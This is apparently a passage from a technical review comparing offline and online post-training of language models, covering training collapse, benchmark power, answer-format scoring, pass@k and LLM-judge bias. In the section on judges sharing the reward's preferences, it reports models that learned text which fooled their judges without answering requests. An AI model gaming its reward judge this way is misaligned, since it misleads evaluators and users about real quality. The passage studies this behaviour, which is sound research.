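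The form of the loss probably explains the collapse. A wrong program has a negative advantage, so the model can always lower the loss by making that program less likely, and in offline training the same program returns on every pass. In online training, the model stops generating a program as it becomes unlikely, so the program drops out of the data. In the PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 loss, the push against a wrong solution fades. The evidence for this explanation is limited to correlations and an argument from the formula. Anand and colleagues did not test whether limiting the push against wrong programs would prevent the collapse.

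Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested a similar explanation for mathematics. They trained a 7B Qwen model with GRPO and made 1,024 updates before collecting new responses. GRPO's usual clipping kept the run stable but excluded many tokens from the updates, and accuracy levelled off early. With much looser clipping, the model learned faster and then collapsed. Just before the collapse, the model gave tokens in below-average responses far lower probabilities than it had when it wrote them.

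The researchers then removed parts of these responses from the loss. Training still collapsed when they removed only the tokens whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its original value, but not when they removed the rest of the response after the first such token. If one token is now 10,000 times less likely, the model will hardly ever reach the text that follows it. But GRPO weights each later token by that token's own change in probability, so a later token whose probability has fallen by only 10% still has almost its full effect, and the model keeps learning from text it hardly ever reaches. This is stronger evidence that old, low-scoring responses can cause collapse, although the model had written these responses itself.

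Anand and colleagues argue that human code is effectively on-policy at first because language models learn from human code in pre-training, and they cite the near-zero gap as support. But the gap only shows that a model can predict the next token of a human program from the tokens before it. The gap was also near zero for Qwen 0.5B, which solved no MBPP problems by itself.

They also tried replacing the submissions with other human programs for the same problems. The best score rose from 42% to 46% with the first replacement set and did not rise further with the second. The 4-point gain may be noise, because the initial run in this test peaked 6 points lower than the earlier run with the same model and learning rate. The first replacement run still fell to 1% after ten passes, while the second ended at 31%.

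### The same supervised loss with newer and older samples

Even when a loss uses only correct answers, the results can depend on how recent those answers are. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. They started with GRPO, removed the KL penalty and the normalisation of rewards, and gave a reward of 1 to correct solutions of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 to all others. These changes reduce GRPO to the ordinary SFT loss on the model's own short, correct solutions.

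They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and compared the method with several others, including CRST, which fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of its own concise solutions. On MATH-500, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.0% | 4,132 |
| CRST, fixed samples | 91.3% | 3,879 |
| On-policy SFT, fresh samples | 91.4% | 1,178 |

Training on fixed samples and on fresh ones gave almost the same accuracy, but only fresh samples made the solutions much shorter. Judged by accuracy alone, the two methods would look equal. With a 1.5B model, CRST was also 2.2 points less accurate than on-policy SFT.

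Zhao and colleagues then kept their own loss and filter and varied only the age of the samples, which makes this one of the clearest tests of how the source of the responses affects training. With older samples, the model's solutions became only a little shorter and its accuracy fell substantially. They concluded that on-policy data, more than the loss or the reward, makes such training work.

This run was semi-online, with $s=50$, rather than fully offline. The researchers generated enough data for 50 steps, trained on it once, and repeated this seven times. The poor result is surprising because Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO did well on mathematics at $s=100$. The SFT loss has no reference model or clipping to limit how far the model moves between datasets, which may have contributed to the difference. The researchers tested this on one model and one benchmark and did not describe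 tuning the older-sample version separately.

Online training, which uses fresh samples from the model, can also collapse. When the model generated samples at lower temperatures, which make its choices more predictable, solutions became too short and accuracy fell. Dividing each solution's loss by its length caused both accuracy and length to fall to nearly zero after about 250 steps.

### Comparisons that included an online method

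Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed a loss for old samples, called OAPL. For each problem, they estimate a baseline from the rewards of $G$ responses:

$$\hat V=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\exp(r_i/\beta)$$

Training then minimizes the squared difference between $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$ and $r_i-\hat V$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. If two of eight responses are correct and $\beta=1$, then $\hat V=0.36$, and the loss is lowest when each correct response is 1.9 times as likely as under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and each wrong one is 0.7 times as likely. Making a wrong response less likely than that increases the loss, unlike in the code experiments that collapsed.

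On mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained with OAPL, refreshing the generator every 50 steps, and with GRPO on responses at most one step old. Averaged over three runs, OAPL did better on all three competition benchmarks. But the two methods differed in their loss as well as in the age of their responses, so an OAPL run with fresh samples would be needed to tell whether the older responses hurt performance.

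Their code experiment came closer to offline training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote eight programs for each prompt, and the researchers trained it on those programs for about 400 updates without collecting more. The updated model then answered 4,000 of the prompts again, and they trained it for four more passes. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the result matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which another group had trained from the same starting model and prompts with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 programs, and DeepCoder used about 650,000. The researchers kept the best of four checkpoints. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they used their own lower measurement for the comparison.

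Tian and colleagues got a similar result on mathematics after fixing the collapse in their own runs. Their method collected responses four times over 4,096 updates, while standard GRPO did so 1,024 times. Its average accuracy across five benchmarks matched or beat GRPO's on four of five models, and it took about two-thirds as long.

Standard losses work less well with older responses. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for GRPO and two of its variants as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. A correction for older tokens raised accuracy at every setting, but accuracy still fell as the number of updates rose.

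When another model writes the fixed responses, the loss and settings can determine whether training does harm. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct offline on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and online on its own solutions. Their offline GRPO applies a GRPO-style loss to the fixed solutions.

| | GSM8K | AIME 2026 |
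|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.0% | 16.7% |
| SFT | 87.6% | 6.7% |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 6.7% |
| DPO | 94.2% | 13.3% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 20.0% |

DPO learned from the same teacher's solutions as offline GRPO and did as well as online GRPO on GSM8K, so the 6.4-point gap between offline and online GRPO is weak evidence for online training. DPO used a tenth of the learning rate of SFT and offline GRPO, and trained on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions. It may have kept its score because it changed the model less. The starting model already scored 94%, so GSM8K could show damage but hardly any improvement. AIME has too few problems to settle the question. Another DPO run in the same paper scored 30.0% on it, but that meant solving only nine problems instead of four.

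### What remains of the case for online training

Training on reasoning and code tasks doesn't seem to require new responses at every step. Ritter et al. and Tian et al. went hundreds of updates without collecting new responses, and their models performed about as well as models trained with GRPO. However, both groups had to change the loss to make this work, and both collected new responses at least once during training.

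It is less clear whether a single fixed dataset is enough. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 improved with one, but no one knows how much GRPO would have improved it. The closest matched test in mathematics is still Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO, in which the online model did better. OAPL's main result on code comes from the model trained on a second round of data. Ritter and colleagues have released the checkpoint from the first round, and testing it against DeepCoder would show how far one dataset can go.

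The collapse on human code is weak evidence that programming needs online training. It could have happened because people rather than the models wrote the programs, or because the loss kept lowering the probability of incorrect ones. Training the same models with the same loss on a fixed set of their own programs would separate these two causes. DPO's failure on CodeContests could likewise be due to the settings used.

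## Which metrics can show an online gain

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the closest matched comparison so far, online DPO scored 5.0 points higher than offline DPO on Math500. Many benchmarks could not have shown a gain of that size. A benchmark needs enough questions to distinguish the difference from chance, and the offline model must get enough of them wrong to leave room for improvement. The scoring rule must reward the skill that improved. The score should also be independent of the training reward, because otherwise a model can raise its score without getting better.

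### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its developers could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p=0.5$, this is 3.9 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. The standard error of the difference between two separately scored models is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 5.5 points.

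A study also needs enough power, which is the chance of getting a statistically significant result when a real difference exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. With the usual 5% significance threshold, 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or about 15 points on HumanEval. The study would detect a true gain of 3 points only about 8% of the time, so a non-significant result would be almost no evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

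Comparing the models question by question reduces the error, because both fail many of the same questions. McNemar's test does this by counting only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly. Suppose the online model solves eight more HumanEval problems than the offline one, a lead of 4.9 points. If the online model alone solves 20 problems and the offline model alone solves 12, the lead is $8/\sqrt{32}=1.4$ standard errors and could easily be chance. If the counts are 10 and 2, the same lead is 2.3 standard errors and is significant.

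Sampling several answers to each question helps too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the difference that a paired test can detect when each model answers every question $K$ times:

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, and sampling more answers per question reduces their effect. $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from question to question, and only adding questions reduces its effect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising $K$ from 1 to 10 lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example uses $\omega^2=1/9$, but its assumptions imply $1/12$. With the correct value, the same increase in $K$ lowers the detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8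 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Pairing typically halved the variance, and most of what remained came from variation among a model's answers to the same question. On MATH500, the standard error due to the choice of questions was usually less than half of the error due to sampled answers. Using those ratios and $p=0.5$, the smallest differences detectable with 80% power are, in points:

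| Benchmark | Questions | Scored separately | Paired | Paired, ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 15.5 | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| Math500 | 500 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Wang's own figures for HumanEval are lower, at 11 points for separate scores, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated sampling. These are the smallest observed differences that would be significant, and a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. The AlpacaEval row is the least certain because its judge returns probabilities, which usually vary less than right-or-wrong scores, and Wang studied only benchmarks that check correctness.

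PPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K, after training on UltraFeedback, is too small to detect reliably from single answers, even with pairing. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged over 50 solutions per problem on Math500, which lowers the detectable difference to about 2.9 points, so their 5.0-point gap is large enough to detect. The online leads of 10 to 30 points on AlpacaEval are also well above the smallest difference that benchmark can detect. A shortage of questions therefore cannot explain why some studies find online and offline training equal on chat, unless the true gain in those studies is much smaller.

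Related questions carry less information than independent ones, and the table does not account for this. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that its standard error was three times as large after accounting for this grouping. XSTest's matched safe and unsafe prompts are related in a similar way.

### Ceilings and floors

Sampling error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. If the offline model scores 50% on GSM8K, a detectable gain of 5.5 points means correcting 11% of its errors. The starting model in Nikolich and colleagues' experiment scored 94.0%. From there, a detectable gain of about 2.3 points would mean correcting almost 40% of the remaining errors, and some of those may come from faulty reference answers, which training can't fix.

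A floor has the same effect. A model that fails every problem in a set can improve a great deal before it solves one, but its score will not change until then. Partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes, can reveal some of that progress.

Once models solve a fair share of a benchmark's problems, a set of 30 has the same sampling error whether the problems are hard or easy. Developers sometimes defend small benchmarks by arguing that hard problems can't be guessed. Wang accepts this argument when a model solves an important open problem, because one such success is informative.

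### Training runs and evaluation settings

Pairing and repeated sampling make the comparison between two particular models more precise, but they don't show whether the two methods would rank the same way if researchers trained the models again with the data in a different order. Researchers need several training runs per method to test this.

Detecting a difference between training methods can take many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between repeated runs than between any of the training recipes tested. Detecting the largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would have taken about 40. Few comparisons of offline and online training report three or more runs of each method.

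A single run can be misleading. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with many methods in one code base. At first, DPO scored exactly 51.2% on GSM8K in every run at 1.5 billion parameters, which looked like perfect precision. The scores were identical because a software default kept the data in the same order regardless of the random seed. After Li fixed this, DPO averaged 49.1% over three runs, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%.

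Li also compared DPO with 19 variants, using five runs of each, and found none significantly better. Li claims that five runs give 80% power to detect a 1-point effect, but DPO's scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, five runs give 80% power only for differences of at least about 4 points, or 5.5 after Li's correction for testing so many variants. The two best variants led DPO by 4.1 and 3.9 points, so they may well be better.

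Evaluation settings add further variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluates nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH500, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, one more correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 points, and the paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluations.

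Changing the sampling temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters shifted its AIME score by up to 8. When Hochlehnert and colleagues scored published models under the same set-up, most gains from online training on DeepSeek's small distilled models were no larger than chance variation. Online training on base models produced clearer gains. Studies that copy the score of an online-trained competitor from another paper, as the PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 comparison did, cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of test settings.

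### A gain on GSM8K that disappears on MATH

Li's main experiment included one online method that trained well, SGRPO, a form of GRPO that computes its loss token by token. The preference data came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and SFT used the reference solutions. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO (online) | 58.0% | 26.6% |
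| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

SGRPO led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, more than the benchmark's sampling error can explain, and the standard deviation across three runs was about 0.6 points for each method. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, it led by 0.08 points, or four problems. Even if the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval is only about −1.7 to +1.8 points. This is stronger evidence of parity than most null results, although the interval leaves out variation between training runs.

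The spread among all five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. Li describes the rankings as inverted between the two tasks, but the differences on MATH are too small to establish any ranking there.

None of the models trained on MATH, so the result shows only that an advantage gained on grade-school problems did not carry over to competition problems. A benchmark can fail to show a real gain because it tests something the training did not change. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on harder problems and found an online gain on similar ones.

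Li found an even smaller spread, 0.47 points, in the average score across three general benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. These are multiple-choice tests, normally scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. The model doesn't have to write anything, so these scores are a poor measure of improvements in its written responses.

The 8.9-point gap also depends on the choice of methods. SGRPO led SFT, the best offline method in the table, by only 3.6 points. Two other online versions of GRPO scored far below DPO, one at 39.6% after a single epoch and the other at 5.2% after training failed. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO was 1.5 points behind DPO. Li suggests that only the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. SGRPO also used more compute than DPO, about 2.8 GPU-hours compared with 0.33 at 1.5 billion parameters.

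These are small models from one family. Li, the paper's only author, did not run any online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether SGRPO's lead would hold for larger models.

### Strict and flexible answer matching

A model can also gain on GSM8K by learning to present its answers in the format the scorer requires. Strict matching accepts an answer only if it appears in that format, while flexible matching usually takes the last number in the response. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching, so it apparently solved more than half of the test problems without receiving credit under strict matching.

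SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible one, while SimPO lowered both:

| 3-billion-parameter model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |

DPO raised the model's score by 5.8 points under strict matching but lowered it by 20 points under flexible matching. The flexible score is probably closer to mathematical ability here, but it can also be wrong, because it uses the last number in the response, which may not be the answer if the model keeps writing after giving it.

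This may explain a reversal that Li reports at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO went from the worst method on smaller models to the best. This holds for strict matching, where SimPO scored 85.8%, 2.0 points ahead of DPO. With flexible matching, it scored 81.0%, 4.0 points behind DPO and fourth of the five methods.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the two scores differed by less than 1.5 points for every offline method, so format does not explain the differences among those methods. But Li gives no flexible score for SGRPO. Online training rewards the model whenever the scorer accepts an answer, so it directly reinforces the accepted format. Some of SGRPO's 8.9-point lead could come from learning the format, and rescoring its saved responses with flexible matching would show whether it does.

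Missing answer lines can be common even after training meant to improve reasoning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one fine-tuned model omitted the requested answer line in 70% of its Greek responses. Extra training on the format cut this to 26%. Reporting the share of unreadable answers alongside accuracy would reveal this problem in any comparison.

### One attempt or many

A gain can also depend on how many attempts a model gets. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its pass@k score is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over the problems. Suppose model A solves each problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B scores higher at pass@1 (60% to 30%), but model A scores higher at pass@3 (about 66% to 60%).

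| | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30.0% | 65.7% | 99.7% |
| Model B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Model B is twice as accurate with one attempt. With three attempts, model A is already ahead, and with 16 it solves almost everything.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in real models. They compared models before and after online training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k=128$. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell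 steadily.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one on 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME, it did so on five of the six problems they could assess. The code results show the same pattern, and a program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

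The loss of variety in the trained model's word choices explains only part of the reversal. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's, its score at large $k$ improved slightly, but the starting model remained ahead. They conclude that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not teach it new ways of reasoning.

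These results don't show that offline preference training does better at large $k$, because the experiments did not include DPO. They included a distilled model, trained offline by SFT on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which outperformed its starting model at every $k$. That gain more likely came from the stronger teacher's solutions than from the fixed dataset, since an offline dataset of the model's own solutions would contain nothing new.

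The reversal does not always occur either. In Xu and colleagues' ablation on programming contests, tuned PPO still solved more problems than SFT with 1,000 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to this line of work, reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method samples repeatedly to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trains it online. This shows that training with an online stage can expand what a model solves, but the new reasoning may come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

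Pass@k scores also depend on how the attempts are generated. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compared two models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. With 16 attempts at a fixed prompt, the model trained online produced nearly the same proof each time, and it solved more problems when the prompts varied. The model trained with SFT gave varied proofs from a fixed prompt and did worse when the prompts varied. The two models came from different projects, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a pass@k score from one fixed prompt can understate what an online model can solve.

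Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, can hide gains at $k=1$. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of samples and also under greedy decoding. If online training raises the sampled rate to 95%, the sampled score rises by 35 points and the greedy score stays the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the behaviour being measured.

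The best value of $k$ depends on how the model will be used. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer, so a gain at $k=1$ helps them even if the starting model could have found the answer in 100 attempts. Large $k$ matters more in theorem proving or programming, where software can pick out a successful attempt.

### When the judge shares the reward's preferences

Chat evaluations often use an LLM judge instead of an answer checker, and the judge's preferences may overlap with the training reward. In a hypothetical example, offline and online training both improve correctness by 2 units, but offline training improves style by 3 and online training improves it by 8, because the online model keeps finding new ways to raise its reward. A judge that scores style as the reward model does, and adds the two, would show gains of 5 and 10, while a checker that ignores style would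 show equal gains. Ivison and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparison had this kind of overlap, since both the reward and the judge reflected GPT-4's preferences.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a related bias. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then used SFT to train a separate student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For each pair of judges, the researchers computed the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

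| Judges compared | Mistral 7B students: Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 14B students: Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7%, 18.4% | 37.1%, 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1%, 19.8% | 25.4%, 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5%, 1.4% | 1.0%, 2.3% |

The bias was strong whenever Gemini was one of the two judges and almost absent when they were GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar answers. If so, replacing one with the other would give little protection against the bias. The students in this experiment imitated the judge's own writing, which ties them to the judge more closely than a reward model that shares some of its preferences would. The scores are therefore not an estimate of the bias in comparisons of DPO and PPO.

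Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained chat models online, using GRPO, on the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results. When the smaller judge gave a score without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's score began to fall, so the training reward alone would have shown steady improvement.

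When the judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but because the models had found a pattern of text that misled the judges without answering the request. One of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of much stronger models. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, judged those comparisons. Using a different judge for evaluation therefore does not always make the score independent of the reward.

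Testing the judges on existing answers would not have predicted this. After training, the judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally on a fixed set of responses, yet they produced very different chat models. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers a model has learned to write for a judge. Liu and colleagues did not train any model offline, so their results don't show how much less an offline method would exploit the same judges. Reading a sample of the winning responses is an easy way to catch the worst cases of exploitation.

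### When the judge misses errors

A judge can miss an online gain as well as exaggerate one. If online training makes answers correct more often but no better written, a judge that responds mainly to style will record little or no improvement. Feuer and colleagues found that compressing an answer lowered its score far more than inserting a factual error did, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

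Suppose the judge marks single answers right or wrong and is correct for a proportion $c$ of them, with the same error rate for right and wrong answers and for both models. A true gain of $\Delta$ then appears as $(2c-1)\Delta$. With 97% accuracy, a 10-point gain appears as 9.4 points. With 65% accuracy, it appears as 3 points, and detecting it takes about 11 times as many questions as with a judge that makes no mistakes.

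Judges show both accuracy levels in practice, sometimes on the same benchmark. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), recent judges marked about 96% to 97% of all answers correctly but only about 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones. With the simplest prompt, ambiguous answers accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. Longer instructions raised accuracy on these answers from 61.8% to 66.3% but lowered it on the clearer ones.

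Judges also become less reliable as tasks get harder. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared their scores with those of a program on tasks in which a model must call software tools in the right order. When GPT-5 judged a 3-billion-parameter model without seeing the correct solution, its agreement with the program fell from 87.3% on easy tasks to 73.3% on hard ones. When it saw the solution, agreement on hard tasks rose to 76.9%, but was still lower than the 86.0% on easy tasks.

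Professional judgement is even harder to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An LLM judge's marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners, who found serious weaknesses in the models' legal analysis.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't give the judge a reference solution for each prompt, so their scores are least informative where correctness is hardest to assess. If a judge were only 65% accurate on such prompts, a 10-point online gain would be measured as 3 points. AlpacaEval could not reliably detect a 3-point gain from one answer per prompt, even with all 805 of its prompts and a paired test.

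## Explanations of the gap, tested against the cases

An LLM judge can hide a gain from online training by missing errors, or inflate one by favoring the traits that were rewarded in training. The metric is therefore one possible explanation for the mixed results so far. The three main alternatives are that offline data lack the responses most useful for training the model, that checking an answer is easier to learn than producing one, and that online methods had better rewards or tuning.

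These explanations make different predictions about task type. If missing responses cause the gap, its size should depend on how far the dataset is from what the model writes, and the task should matter only because it affects that distance. If the cause is that checking is easier than producing, the gap should be widest on long proofs, programs and agent tasks, and disappear when the answer is very short. If the cause is rewards or tuning, the gap should shrink on every task once both methods get the same labels and tuning effort. If the metric is responsible, rescoring the same responses with a different metric should change the gap.

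### One loss with two sources of responses

The main test is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, in which the Google DeepMind researchers kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

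DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while IPO's loss is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$. The paper prints this target as $\beta/2$, but it also describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularization, which requires the target to shrink as $\beta$ grows.

Instead of human annotators, the researchers used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which they trained on each public dataset and used to relabel the dataset's pairs. Offline IPO trained on those pairs directly. For online IPO, they fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs and used it to label the new responses. The golden model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline.

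The researchers compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so neither method could score higher just by changing the model more. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online IPO generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The difference between the peaks was smaller on the Chatbot Arena and harmlessness data.

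Tuning probably doesn't explain this lead. The offline results combine runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while online IPO used one setting throughout. That setting came partly from earlier tuning on the summarization data, but online IPO also led on the three datasets where nobody had tuned it.

A biased judge is also an unlikely cause of the gap, because the golden model's preferences define quality in this experiment. However, the setup is less realistic because the test prompts came from the training set and a model's preferences are simpler than those of a crowd of people. None of the datasets focuses on mathematics or code, so the results can't be used to compare the gap across the task types in the usual summary. They are still evidence against the claim that offline and online training perform equally well on chat.

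### What the DeepMind researchers ruled out

The researchers tested five possible causes of the online lead:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Offline training on the online run's saved responses, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are poor | Offline training on responses from the final online model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
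| The offline model is bad at ranking responses | Comparison of ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
| Pairwise losses suit offline data badly | Fine-tuning on only the better response in each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Training models with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved responses in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so shuffling them changes only the order. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond some point the win rate dropped sharply. This fits the semi-online results of Lanchantin and colleagues, in which slightly old responses worked almost as well as new ones. With IPO, it seems to matter that the model trains on a response at about the time it would have generated it.

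Offline training hardly helped when both responses in each pair came from the final online model, even though that model had a very high win rate. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs taken from two later stages of online training. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting model had gone through SFT on both responses in every pair, which made the dataset close to on-policy at the start of training.

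The ranking accuracy results help explain why offline models can rank well but write badly. Offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly and online models slightly under 50%, yet the online models wrote better responses. Training lowered the likelihood of the dataset's preferred responses in every run, most of all in the offline runs. The IPO and DPO losses both allow this drop because $h$ still grows if the rejected response's likelihood falls further than the preferred one's.

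How much the order of the responses matters depends on the loss. With plain fine-tuning on the better response, the shuffled online responses worked about as well as online training. With larger models, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online responses narrowed on two of the three datasets tested, so order may matter less for today's much larger models.

### What it means for data to miss a response

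The shuffling test concerns the variety of responses in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage differently, as a limit on how much more likely training can make a response than it was under the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

They assume that the reference model wrote the training responses. DPO's guarantee requires this limit to hold for every possible model $\pi$, a condition they call global coverage. Online training with a reward model requires it only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best model is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in both cases, but $C$ can be smaller for the online method.

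The KL limit follows from the online objective. If all rewards are between $-R$ and $R$, no model can gain more than $2R$ in average reward over the reference model. The best model's penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ cannot exceed that gain, or the reference model would score higher. Its KL divergence is therefore at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because it never measures the penalty on the trained model's own responses.

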